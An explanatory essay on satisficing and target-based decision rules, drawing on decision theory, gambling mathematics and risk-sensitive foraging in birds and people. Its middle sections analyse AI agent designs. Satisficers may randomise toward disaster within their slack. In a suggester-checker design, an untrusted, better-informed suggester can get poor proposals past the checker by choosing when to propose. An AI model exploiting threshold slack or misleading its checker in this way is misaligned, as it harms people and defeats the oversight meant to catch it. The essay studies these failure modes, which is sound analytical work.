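Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, proved this for gambles whose probabilities are given. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended it to Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. If someone's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, we cannot tell from them alone whether she is maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

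The result is less surprising given how decision theorists measure utility. They ask for the probability p at which a person would be indifferent between getting an outcome x for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise. That p is the utility of x. As Bordley and LiCalzi point out, utilities are therefore already probabilities, and with a random target, the utility of x can be read as the probability that x meets the target.

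In the example, the sure $50 and the coin flip are both worth $50 on average, and the person prefers the sure $50 because her target is more likely to be low than high. Castagnoli and Li Calzi explain risk aversion this way, as the result of a pessimistic benchmark. Bordley and LiCalzi add that if a person's most likely target is what she already has, she will avoid risks when she stands to gain and seek them when she stands to lose, which is the pattern Kahneman and Tversky described in prospect theory.

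Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that, in ordinary terms, the target might be what the person would get by walking away from the choice, a minimum she needs but knows only roughly, or what someone in her position could fairly expect. They find none of these readings completely convincing.

### Is satisficing maximising in disguise?

The theorem shows that every maximiser of a bounded, increasing utility is trying to meet a target, but it doesn't show that satisficers and maximisers are the same. The maximiser doesn't settle for a good-enough chance of meeting its target. If it is offered a 70% chance and a 71% chance, it has to take the 71%. Bordley and LiCalzi say explicitly that they borrow the language of targets from satisficing but keep the principle of optimising.

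The target also doesn't have to be modest. If the paperclip agent can make at most 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and it is an ordinary maximiser with utility equal to the number of paperclips, then the matching target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10¹⁰¹. Nine paperclips meet it with probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁰¹. The long shot meets it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is slightly higher, so the agent gambles. It is accurate to say that this agent is trying to reach a target, but that doesn't make it easy to satisfy.

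The translation also has conditions. If utility has no upper limit, it can't be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and no target matches it. The target must be independent of the outcome as well. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target return depends on inflation. Say she needs 8% when inflation is high and 3% when it is low, and that the two are equally likely. One portfolio returns 6% in high inflation and nothing in low, and another does the reverse. The first never meets her target and the second meets it half the time. Yet both have the same chances of the same returns, so no utility function of the return alone could tell them apart. (In this case there is a remedy, which is to measure returns and targets after inflation.)

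*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that a utility over several attributes can't always be written as the probability of meeting targets. The simplest version, in which an option must meet a separate target for every attribute, fails easily. A job-seeker might assign a utility of 1 to a job with good pay and a good climate, 0.8 to a job with only one of the two, and 0 to a job with neither. If these utilities are the probabilities of meeting both targets, then a poor climate meets her climate target with probability 0.8, and poor pay meets her pay target with probability 0.8. A job with poor pay and a poor climate must then meet both targets with probability at least 0.6, but its utility of 0 requires that probability to be 0.

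Two of the five rules are maximisers by definition. The capped-utility maximiser has a utility function that is flat above t. The target-probability maximiser assigns utility 1 to outcomes of at least t and 0 to the rest, which in the theorem's terms means that its target is not random. The claim that a satisficer is just a maximiser with an unusual utility function is therefore true of these two rules, and the theorem isn't needed to show it. The guarantee comes close to being a maximiser, since whenever some action is certain to succeed, it accepts exactly the actions that the target-probability maximiser would be willing to take.

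An expected-utility satisficer is not secretly maximising the expectation of some other utility, W. Suppose it accepts any option that averages at least nine paperclips. It is willing to take either ten paperclips for certain or nine for certain, so if it were maximising expected W, ten and nine would have the same value under W. A coin flip between ten and eight paperclips would then have the same expected W as one between nine and eight. But the satisficer accepts the first, which averages 9, and refuses the second, which averages 8.5, so it can't be maximising expected W.

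The probability threshold fails the same test, and the failure is easier to show. With p = 0.95, the agent is indifferent between a 96% chance of success and certain success. A maximiser would be indifferent only if it valued success and failure equally. One could still invent a utility function that rewards the agent for acting as a satisficer would, but it would depend on the agent's choices as well as their outcomes.

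An expected-utility satisficer doesn't need to rank actions. In *Subjective expected utility without preferences*, Bouyssou and Marchant consider someone who judges each action "attractive" or "unattractive" without comparing it with any other. They give conditions under which her judgements reveal a utility for outcomes and a probability for events, such that the attractive actions are those whose expected utility is above some threshold. A maximiser could use this information to rank the attractive actions, but her rule doesn't rank them.

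## Why can a satisficer flip a coin when a better sure plan exists?

Suppose an expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 10 has found two plans. Plan A gives it a utility of 12 for certain. Plan B is a fair coin flip that gives 21 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected utility is ½ × 21 + ½ × 0 = 10.5. Plan A is better on average and carries no risk, but the agent only checks whether a plan's expected utility is at least 10. Both plans pass, so the agent has no reason to prefer A and may take either.

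The satisficer has no reason to prefer B either. It follows its rule perfectly whether it always takes plan A or always flips the coin. Its choice depends on something outside the rule, such as which plan it found first (see "Which acceptable action will a satisficer take?"). So someone who knows only the agent's rule and threshold can't rule out the coin flip, but the example doesn't show that satisficers are reckless. Some other rules do require a gamble (see "When does needing to reach a target make gambling the best choice?").

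An agent following Simon's own rule would reject plan B because one of its two possible outcomes is 0. A capped-utility maximiser would also reject it, valuing it at only 5, against 10 for plan A. The satisficer here accepts plan B only because it averages the outcomes before comparing the result with its threshold.

Averaging first makes more sense when an agent faces the same choice many times, as in a bandit problem, where it repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown pay-outs. A single flip of plan B reaches 10 half the time. The average result reaches 10 about 69% of the time over 100 flips and about 93% over 1,000, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Plan A would still be better every time. When the agent chooses only once, there are no other results to offset a bad one.

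### How much harm fits under the threshold?

Plan B already included a coin flip, but an agent can also create a gamble by rolling dice to decide which plan to follow. A satisficer can then accept a mixture of plans that includes one it would reject on its own.

Suppose a third plan, C, gives 0 for certain. The satisficer rejects it. But the satisficer could instead roll a die, follow plan A if it shows 1 to 5, and follow plan C if it shows 6. The expected utility of this procedure is 5/6 × 12 + 1/6 × 0 = 10, which just meets the threshold. The satisficer may therefore accept a one-in-six chance of following a plan it would reject on its own.

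To find the limit in general, let V be the expected utility of the best available plan and w that of the worst, with the threshold t somewhere between them. If the agent follows the worst plan with probability q and the best plan otherwise, the mixture is acceptable when

(1 − q)V + qw ≥ t

which rearranges to

q ≤ (V − t)/(V − w)

The numerator is the agent's slack, the amount by which its best plan exceeds what it needs. The denominator is how much the agent loses by following the worst plan instead of the best. Adding a third plan can't raise the limit, because replacing the best plan with any other can only lower the average.

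*Other-izing*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, uses a case like this against satisficing. The threshold is 0.95, policy X has an expected utility of 0.98 and policy Y has an expected utility of 0. The formula gives (0.98 − 0.95)/(0.98 − 0) ≈ 0.031, so the agent may follow Y about 3% of the time. The entry grants that satisficing is more realistic than maximising for an agent with limited computing power, but says that the mixture gives up a needlessly large amount of utility and that we would probably be fairly disturbed to find an otherwise well-aligned AI doing this.

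In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave a more extreme case. Their agent needs an expected utility of at least 2 × 10¹⁵, and it has found a plan that guarantees 10¹⁶, five times as much. It could also destroy 10¹⁶ units of utility, so w = −10¹⁶. The limit is

(10¹⁶ − 2 × 10¹⁵)/(10¹⁶ + 10¹⁶) = 0.4

and the agent may cause the disaster with a probability of up to 40%.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own mixture is milder. The agent carries out the excellent plan with probability 30%, does nothing with probability 60%, and causes the disaster with probability 10%. Its expected utility is

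0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10¹⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁵

which is exactly the threshold. One can think of the slack of 8 × 10¹⁵ as a budget. Each percentage point of probability that the agent moves from the excellent plan to doing nothing costs 10¹⁴, and each point it moves to the disaster costs twice as much. Sixty points of nothing and ten of disaster use up the whole budget. Spent on disaster alone, the budget buys 40 points, and spent on doing nothing it buys 80.

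It is hard to see what the agent gains by randomising. A satisficer's mediocre result is usually justified because finding a better one would have taken too much effort. This justifies taking plan B if the agent never found plan A. It doesn't justify the mixtures, because each of them needs the excellent plan to bring the average up to the threshold, so the agent has already found that plan and still risks not using it. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, made a similar point in passing, assuming everyone would agree that it is a bad idea to build an AI that works out the right action, takes it 99% of the time and acts at random the other 1%.

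A designer can block some of these mixtures by making the agent test each action again just before taking it. Suppose the die has landed on 6. The next action is now plan C for certain, with an expected utility of 0, so the agent rejects it. The mixture passes only if the agent tests the whole procedure once, in advance, and then follows through. But retesting doesn't block plan B, because its coin lands after the agent has committed itself, and it doesn't stop an agent from building a machine that rolls the die and acts on the result.

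The formula limits how often the agent may follow a bad plan, not how often it may get a bad outcome. In the example, the agent may follow plan C with a probability of at most one in six, yet plan B gives it a one-in-two chance of the same outcome, 0. This can happen because plan B offers a prize of 21, which no available plan gives for certain. To limit the probability of the worst outcome, we have to set V and w to the values of the best and worst possible outcomes instead of the best and worst plans. With a prize of 21, the agent may then accept up to a (21 − 10)/21 chance of getting nothing, or about 52%.

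This limit becomes useless with bigger prizes. The paperclip agent in the previous section needed nine paperclips on average and could gamble on making 10¹⁰¹. It could accept that gamble even if the probability of making nothing were as high as 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁰¹, which is almost 1.

### Why does a lower threshold leave more room for harm?

A low threshold sounds like the cautious choice, since an agent that needs less should have less reason to go to extremes. But lowering t increases the slack, V − t, and the agent may spend the slack on anything. Here is the limit for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent at other thresholds:

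| Threshold | Highest acceptable probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0% |
| 9 × 10¹⁵ | 5% |
| 6 × 10¹⁵ | 20% |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 40% |
| 0 | 50% |

At a threshold of 0, which doing nothing would meet, the agent may toss a coin between its best plan and the disaster. At 10¹⁶ it has no room for such a gamble, but only because it must take the best plan available, as a maximiser would. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the permitted harm, but each increase brings back some of the maximising that the threshold was supposed to avoid. The 2013 post called maximisation impossible and satisficing "too weak".

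The slack also grows if the threshold stays fixed while the agent gets better at finding plans, so a threshold that was fairly tight when the designer set it can later become loose. With w = −10 and t = 2, an agent whose best plan is worth 3 may choose the worst plan with a probability of up to 1/13, or about 8%. If it then discovers a plan worth 10, the limit rises to 40%, and with a plan worth 100 it rises to 89%.

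Making the disaster worse lowers the probability that the threshold allows. With V = 10 and t = 2, a disaster worth −10 can have a probability of 40%, while one worth −1,000 can have a probability of only about 0.8%. The average loss in both cases is about 8, or V − t (0.4 × 20 and 0.008 × 1,010). A threshold on expected utility guarantees only that the agent will fall short of its best plan by no more than V − t on average. That shortfall may be a small certain loss or a small chance of a huge one.

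That gives some protection, provided the utility function is right about how bad the disasters are. If the designer gives human extinction a large enough negative utility, the agent may accept only a tiny probability of it. But if the scale runs from 0 to 1, no outcome can have a utility below 0, and in Arbital's example the agent may take a 3% chance of the outcome the designer rated worst.

### What if the component proposing the plans knows more?

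So far the agent has chosen its own gambles. Its rule gives it no reason to choose a bad one, so one might reasonably doubt that it ever would. A bad choice is more plausible if something else proposes the plans.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a design with two parts and a default action, such as doing nothing. The first part, the suggester, is intelligent but not fully trusted. It proposes an action with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The second part checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. The design is meant to let a clever suggester find useful actions while the checker keeps out the harmful ones.

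The checker is a satisficer whose threshold is the expected utility of the default. It accepts any proposal that meets this threshold, so the suggester decides which acceptable action the agent takes. Fallenstein and Soares present the check as what makes the design "almost certainly not destructive", a phrase they take from Goertzel, because doing nothing is at least unlikely to destroy the world. But the check compares only expected utilities. Suppose that, on their utility scale of 0 to 1, doing nothing is worth 0.5, the best action is worth 1 and destroying the world is worth 0. A coin flip between the best action and destruction is then also worth 0.5, and the checker would accept it if the suggester could prove this.

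Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a further problem, which arises when the suggester has information that it doesn't share. Their example is a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails. The agent accepts any action with an expected value of at least $20. The bet is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = $30 on average, so it passes easily. (The draft prints $25.)

Suppose the suggester has seen the coin and proposes the bet only when it has landed tails. The checker hasn't seen the coin, so it calculates $30 and accepts. Every bet the agent makes then pays $10, half of what it was supposed to get on average. The checker did the sum correctly with the information it had, but it failed to treat the proposal itself as evidence about the coin.

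If the checker knew the suggester's habits, it could correct for them. Suppose the suggester always proposes the bet on tails, and on heads proposes it with probability h. Given that it has proposed the bet, the expected pay-off is

(10 + 50h)/(1 + h)

and this reaches $20 only if h is at least 1/3. So the bet is acceptable as long as the suggester offers it on heads at least a third as often as on tails. But the checker would have to know h, and the whole point of the suggester is to be cleverer than the checker. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made a related point about self-improving agents when it released Fallenstein and Soares's report *Vingean Reflection* in 2015. An agent that could predict in detail what its smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor.

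With purely logical goals, a suggester can't do this kind of damage by keeping quiet. If the checker has a proof that an action achieves the goal, and the proof's assumptions are true, nothing the suggester knows can make the proof invalid. The worst the suggester can do is hold back a good proposal, so that the agent does nothing. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic, which means that adding information never removes a conclusion. Probabilistic reasoning isn't monotonic. For example, learning that the coin came up tails lowers the bet's expected value from $30 to $10.

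Like a proof, Simon's guarantee can't be overturned by new information. If all of an action's possible outcomes are satisfactory, learning more can only rule some of them out, and the rest will still be satisfactory. In this example, Simon's chooser would refuse the bet from the start because one of its outcomes is $10. The drawback is that he would also refuse it from an honest suggester who didn't know how the coin had landed.

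Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by requiring the agent to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. The agent then sees the coin and bets only on heads. This works in their formal system but loses most of the usefulness of probabilities, because the system can't assign a probability to anything the agent hasn't yet observed. For example, an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella can't observe this afternoon's rain. The paper's abstract, as quoted in the 2013 post, calls the extension to expected utility "very crude" and leaves open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should choose its actions.

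Withheld information is a problem for maximisers too. If the agent could also have had a sure $25, a maximiser relying on the same suggester would have compared $25 with $30, taken the bet and received $10. Raising the satisficer's threshold doesn't help, because any threshold up to $30 still allows the bet, and a higher one rules it out even when the suggester is honest.

### Wouldn't any sensible designer add a preference for the better plan?

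The coin flip seems easy to fix. An agent told to take the best of the acceptable plans it has found will choose A over B. This instruction also rules out every mixture described above, because mixing something worse into the best plan always lowers its expected utility.

Some satisficing designs do prefer the better of two acceptable options. Simon's house-seller takes the highest offer if several acceptable ones arrive on the same day. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a simple learning agent that takes the action with the highest average reward if that average is above its aspiration level, and otherwise picks an action at random. Offered plans A and B with a threshold of 10, it would take A.

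But many sensible people have left the preference out. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that researchers who built AI planning systems generally treated all plans that achieve the goal as equally good. When success was uncertain, they could look for the plan most likely to succeed, but if the system can't fully observe its surroundings, the best plan may be infinitely long. In 1995 Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld instead accepted any plan whose probability of success exceeded a given threshold. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) points out that engineers, too, may be indifferent among designs that meet a specification, and that when improving one measure of performance worsens another, "the best design" may not be well defined without more information about what they want.

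A satisficer's indifference between good-enough plans does little harm when all the candidates are ordinary. A planner that accepts a 96% chance of delivering a parcel when it could have had 99% delivers, on average, three fewer parcels in every hundred. The indifference becomes dangerous when the possible plans include disastrous ones, which the people who built such planners mostly had no reason to think about.

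Other designers leave the preference out because they want to avoid it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected total within a given range. In the simplest case, such an agent freely chooses an action and then, if necessary, mixes in enough of a "counteracting" action to bring the average back into the range. If the top of the range is the highest total the agent could achieve, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer. If the range is 10 to 11, it can't always take plan A, because 12 is above the range. It could flip the coin in plan B, which averages 10.5, or take plan A most of the time and plan C otherwise. The designers include this randomising deliberately, to avoid maximising.

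A designer with that worry can't just add back the preference for better options. Once an agent has found all its options, taking the best acceptable one is the same as maximising, provided any option is acceptable. The threshold matters only while the agent is still searching. Any safety therefore comes from the agent not having found the extreme plans, which is less reassuring when the agent is good at searching.

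The preference favours plans with higher expected utility, not safer plans, and plan A happened to be both. Raise the prize for heads from 21 to 25 and plan B averages 12.5, against 12 for plan A. A plain satisficer could still take either one, but a satisficer with the added preference now has to flip the coin. In the same way, the preference would make the paperclip agent give up nine certain paperclips for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹. Someone who fully trusts the utility scale would call these gambles the better plans, but a designer who trusted it that far would have had little reason to build a satisficer, except to save search effort.

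## When does needing to reach a target make gambling the best choice?

The satisficer in the previous section could take or refuse the coin flip. A target-probability maximiser sometimes has to take such a gamble, because it always chooses the action most likely to bring an outcome of at least t.

The threshold is still 10, but the agent now chooses between two different plans. Plan C now gives 9 for certain, replacing the earlier worthless plan of that name. Plan D gives 10 or 0 on a fair coin flip. Plan D averages only 5, and its best outcome beats plan C by just 1. But plan D has a 50% chance of reaching 10 and plan C has none, so the target-probability maximiser must choose plan D.

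The agent would still have to gamble if the chance of heads were one in a million, because the sure plan falls just short of 10 and so has no chance of reaching it. It would also have to gamble if tails brought −1,000 instead of 0, since the rule treats every outcome below 10 as the same failure. But if the same agent is offered the earlier plans A (12 for certain) and B (a coin flip for 21 or 0), it takes A, which is certain to reach 10.

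### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the mathematics of this kind of gambling in their 1965 book *How to Gamble if You Must*. Shepp (2009) retells their story, in which you owe the mafia money and will be killed if you don't repay it. You are in a casino with less money than you owe, and the casino offers only one kind of bet, with the odds against you. The problem is to decide how much to stake each time to have the best chance of repaying the debt.

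Say the gambler has $10, needs $20, and can only bet on red at American roulette. Eighteen of the wheel's 38 pockets are red, so each bet doubles her stake with probability 18/38 and loses it otherwise. If she puts the whole $10 on red, she succeeds 47.4% of the time. If she bets $1 at a time until she has $20 or nothing, she succeeds only 25.9% of the time.

To get the second figure, let p be the chance of winning a bet, let q = 1 − p, and let h(i) be her chance of reaching N dollars when she has i dollars and bets $1 at a time. Her next bet takes her to i + 1 or i − 1, so

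h(i) = p × h(i + 1) + q × h(i − 1)

which rearranges to

h(i + 1) − h(i) = (q/p) × (h(i) − h(i − 1))

Each extra dollar therefore raises her chance by q/p times as much as the dollar before it did. Adding up these increases, with h(0) = 0 and h(N) = 1, gives

h(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i)/(1 − (q/p)^N)

For red, q/p = 20/18 = 10/9. With i = 10 and N = 20, the formula gives 0.259. For larger or smaller stakes, i and N count stakes instead of dollars:

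| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching $20 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 47.4% | $10 |
| $5 | 44.8% | $20 |
| $2 | 37.1% | $49 |
| $1 | 25.9% | $92 |
| 10 cents | 0.003% | $190 |

The last column explains the middle one. Every dollar she stakes loses 2/38 of a dollar on average, or about 5.3 cents. She always ends with either $20 or nothing, so her chance of success is the average amount she ends with, divided by 20:

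P(success) = (10 − (2/38) × average total staked)/20

The only way to improve the chance of reaching the target is to stake less in total. A series of $1 bets stakes the same money repeatedly, and the casino's edge applies each time, whereas a single $10 bet stakes each dollar only once.

Bold play means staking everything or just enough to reach the goal, whichever is less. A gambler who has $5 and needs $20 stakes the $5 and, if she wins, stakes the resulting $10. This succeeds 22.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for $1 bets. A gambler with $15 stakes only $5, so if she loses, she still has $10 for a second attempt. Her overall chance of reaching $20 is 72.3%. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy does better than bold play when the odds are fair or unfavourable. Chen (2012) starts from this result to study casinos with inflation.

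Some other strategies do as well as bold play, as Shepp notes. For example, a gambler with $12.50 who plays boldly stakes $7.50 and succeeds 59.2% of the time. She has the same chance if she stakes $2.50 first and plays boldly afterwards. A house limit on bets can change which strategy is best. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, note that betting as much as the limit allows is still best if the limit divides the goal evenly, as $5 divides $20. They show that it need not be best for other limits, such as $6.

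Needing to reach a target justifies large bets only when each additional bet works against the gambler. If she won each bet with probability 20/38 instead of 18/38, a single $10 bet would reach the target 52.6% of the time, while a series of $1 bets would reach it 74.1% of the time. Ross proved that a gambler with favourable odds should always make the smallest bet, as *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* recounts.

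### Birds that have to survive the night

A small bird in winter has a similar problem. It can't feed at night, so if its energy reserves at dusk are too low, it dies before morning. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens modelled such a bird choosing between two food sources that give the same amount on average, one more variable than the other.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. The bird needs reserves of R. Its reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how variable they are. Its chance of survival is

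P(survival) = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Here are some illustrative figures for R = 100:

| Average reserves at dusk | Survival with steady food (σ = 5) | Survival with variable food (σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 90 | 2.3% | 30.9% |

Under what biologists call the energy-budget rule, a bird should choose the steady food if it expects to have more than it needs, because variability can only leave it short. If it expects to have less, it should choose the variable food, because it needs an unusually good day. More variability always helps a bird in this second situation, though in this model its chance of survival stays below 50%.

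Some psychologists describe this behaviour as satisficing. Houston and Rosenström (2023) object in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that much of the theory assumes animals maximise reproductive value, roughly their expected contribution to future generations. In Stephens's model, that value is zero below R and constant above it. So the bird is satisfied with any reserves above R, but it is a target-probability maximiser because it maximises its chance of having them.

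Thomas Caraco and colleagues first tested the idea in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. Caraco then ran 84 experiments on four birds of a related species, described in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos* (1981). In each experiment, one dish always held the same number of millet seeds. The other was equally likely to hold either of two numbers whose average matched the first dish, such as zero or four seeds against a constant two. The bird learned what the dishes offered over 24 trials, then made 25 free choices. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one dish as a preference.

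At nine in the morning, a bird needed another 602 seeds to get through the next night. Three of the birds first went without food for an hour and then received 120 seeds an hour, or 900 by lights-out. They preferred the constant dish in 26 of 34 experiments and the variable dish in two. Later, two of these birds and the fourth bird went without food for four hours and then received 60 seeds an hour, or only 270 by lights-out. They preferred the variable dish in 19 of 20 experiments and never preferred the constant one. When the supply roughly matched the need, the birds showed no preference in 16 of 30 experiments.

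These results are weaker support than they look because the design had a flaw. To keep the feeding rate steady, Caraco made the wait after each reward proportional to its size. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, point out that the variable dish therefore offered variable waits as well as variable amounts, and animals almost always prefer variable waits to fixed ones. That preference doesn't explain why the birds' choice reversed when food was short. But the proportional waits meant that a hungry bird got about 60 seeds an hour from either dish, so gambling could hardly have saved it. At best, the birds were following a rule that would have helped them in the wild.

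Caraco and colleagues removed the flaw in 1990 by changing the birds' energy needs through temperature instead of feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between four seeds for certain and an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the gamble at 1°C and the sure four at 19°C.

Other species have mostly not followed the rule. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies and found that animals facing variable amounts of food were usually risk-averse and sometimes indifferent. Energy budgets made a difference in only some of the studies. A 2013 review by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden looked for the predicted switch between caution and gambling, which Houston and Rosenström report appeared in 10 of 35 studies. *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* found the opposite of the predicted switch. Well-fed mice were indifferent between a safe and a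 risky source of sugar, and mice deprived of food or water became risk-averse.

Lim and colleagues defend the rule by considering how much a wrong choice reduces survival. In one of their examples, R is 1 and the variable food has σ = 0.33. A bird that expects reserves of 1.1 is sure to survive on the steady food but has only a 62% chance on the variable food. At expected reserves of 1.5 the chance on the variable food is 94%, and at 2.3 it is over 99.99%, so there would be hardly any natural selection against gambling by a well-fed bird. Many of the negative results also come from larger species, which don't starve overnight. This is a fair point about the evidence, but it protects the rule partly by making it predict less, since far from the threshold the rule then allows caution, gambling and indifference alike.

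The rule also has difficulty explaining the order of an animal's choices. According to Houston and Rosenström, a version of the rule for repeated choices predicts that an animal will never leave the variable option after a bad result, because a loss only makes its need more pressing. Monkeys and people often do leave the variable option after a bad result.

### People who must reach a set amount

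Experimenters can put people in the bird's position by making points worthless below a required total. Pietras and Hackenberg (2001), in *Risk-sensitive choice in humans as a function of an earnings budget*, had three adults choose repeatedly between a fixed and a variable number of points, which they could exchange for money only if they collected enough in a block of trials. Brandt, Searcy and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of monetary reserves and rate of gain on human risky choice*, say that the energy-budget rule has described people's choices well in such studies.

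In a larger experiment, reported in *Keep your budget together!*, Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) gave 44 students in Bremen a budget of 5,600 points for each block of 104 choices. In a typical trial, the computer took 80 points and offered a choice between getting 32 back for certain and a 40% chance of getting all 80 back. In nearly all trials, both options returned the same number of points on average. Students had to finish some blocks with at least 2,800 points and others with at least 3,600, while the rest had no minimum. Anyone who finished below the minimum earned nothing for that block.

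These numbers give the students a real reason to gamble. A student who always took the sure option would finish with about 3,200 points, which is enough for the lower requirement but not for the higher. One who always gambled would reach 3,600 roughly one time in twenty, which is poor but better than never. The requirement did affect how often students gambled. However, Wyszynski and Diederich found no sign that students adjusted their gambling within a block as the amount they still needed changed, which a careful target-probability maximiser would do. (They had only one or three seconds for each choice and had to keep track of the remaining trials themselves.)

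An earlier experiment by Diederich and colleagues used the same requirements, but participants started from zero and collected points. They gambled more when the requirement was higher. Sandeep Mishra and colleagues similarly found that people with imaginary debts chose riskier investments if the safer ones couldn't pay off what they owed.

Managers only partly resemble a target-probability maximiser. Wyszynski and Diederich describe studies from the early 1980s in which managers took more risks when they were below their target return. But when the possible losses could ruin the firm, they became less willing to gamble, and some became risk-averse. A target-probability maximiser would not make this exception, because it treats narrowly missing the target and going bankrupt as the same failure.

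Hunger may slightly affect people's willingness to gamble. In *A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist (2020) gave people either a sugared or a sugar-free soft drink before offering them gambles. Combining their results with earlier studies, they found that low blood sugar made people more willing to gamble for food, but not for other rewards. They think the energy-budget rule explains this best. None of these people was close to starving, though, so the rule can apply to them only as a leftover habit.

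### A bonus for success

Most people who care about reaching a target also care about how far they miss it or exceed it. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, proposed a model for them that adds the overall probabilities of success and failure to expected utility. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, a simple version needs only one extra term:

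value of an action = E[U] + k × P(U ≥ t)

where k measures how much the agent cares about success as such. An agent with k = 0 is an ordinary maximiser. As k grows, the agent behaves more and more like a target-probability maximiser.

With t = 10, plan C is worth 9 and plan D is worth 5 + k/2, so the agent gambles only if k is more than 8. It has to value reaching the target almost as much as everything plan C offers. The same k can make the agent more cautious in other choices. If plan B's prize is raised to 25, an ordinary maximiser chooses B over A. For this agent, plan A is worth 12 + k and plan B is worth 12.5 + k/2, so it chooses the safer plan A if k is more than 1. Diecidue and van de Ven use the model to explain why one person can be both risk-averse and risk-seeking.

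They also showed that the model is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the target. In the simple version, adding k to the utility of every outcome of at least t has the same effect as the extra term. So someone who gambles to reach a target isn't necessarily violating expected-utility theory, because she may place a high value on reaching it.

Whether people's utility really jumps is harder to show. Researchers often assume that it jumps at zero, between losing money and not losing it. In *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015) tested this assumption in two experiments and found no support for it, even with simple lotteries. Their result counts against zero as a natural target, but it doesn't rule out jumps at targets people need to meet.

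### When is the gamble reasonable?

A patient needs ten vials of antivenom to survive, and nine are no better than none. Her doctor can have nine vials for certain or toss a coin for ten or none. He should toss the coin. She could receive anywhere from 0 to 10 vials, but the only outcomes that matter are death and survival, and an ordinary maximiser that valued the options that way would toss the coin too. The gambler who owes money to the mafia and the bird at dusk are in the same position. Falling further short makes them no worse off, so they should do whatever gives them the best chance of reaching their target.

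Plans C and D are different because their numbers are already utilities. To the agent, an outcome with a utility of 9 is nearly as good as one with a utility of 10 and much better than one with a utility of 0. If the agent takes plan D, it gives up 4 units of expected utility for a chance to reach a threshold that doesn't correspond to anything it values. If the threshold were 9 instead of 10, plan C would be certain to succeed, and the agent would have no reason to gamble.

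Setting the threshold slightly too high can do far more damage than this. Among the earlier paperclip plans, a target-probability maximiser with a threshold of 9 takes the nine certain paperclips. With a threshold of 11, only the long shot can succeed, so the agent chooses the riskiest plan available and gives up nine certain paperclips for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of reaching its target.

Real needs seldom have a cutoff as sharp as the one in the antivenom case. Houston and Rosenström explain that the bird's all-or-nothing threshold exists only at dusk on the last day that matters. If the bird must also survive tomorrow night, it is better off starting tomorrow with more than the bare minimum of reserves, so value rises gradually with reserves instead of jumping at the threshold. There may also be more than one threshold. Suppose death is worth 0, survival is worth 5, and survival with a chance to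 breed is worth 7. If a bird's average food supply is enough to survive but not to breed, steady food is worth 5. A mild gamble with even odds of surviving or also getting to breed is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 7 = 6. A wilder gamble with even odds of death or breeding is worth only ½ × 0 + ½ × 7 = 3.5, so the bird should take the mild gamble.

An agent may also be able to reduce its need. A reviewer of Caraco's paper suggested that a bird in a permanently poor environment might do better by using less energy than by gambling on food. Likewise, a debtor might be able to negotiate. Bold play is the best way to gamble at bad odds, but it is the best choice only for someone who has no better option than gambling.

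Capping utility at the target avoids the reckless choice of plan D because it gives credit for partial success. But an agent that applied the cap to vials of antivenom would take the nine vials and let the patient die. Whether a rule should give such credit depends on whether falling slightly short is really better than falling far short. For the two pairs of plans, whose numbers are utilities, the rules give these verdicts with a threshold of 10:

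| Rule | A (12 for certain) or B (21 or 0) | C (9 for certain) or D (10 or 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | A, since 12 beats 10.5 | C, since 9 beats 5 |
| Simon's all-outcomes rule | A, since B might give 0 | Neither, until the threshold falls to 9, and then C |
| Expected-utility satisficer | Either, since both average at least 10 | Neither, since they average 9 and 5 |
| Target-probability maximiser | A, since 100% beats 50% | D, since 50% beats 0% |
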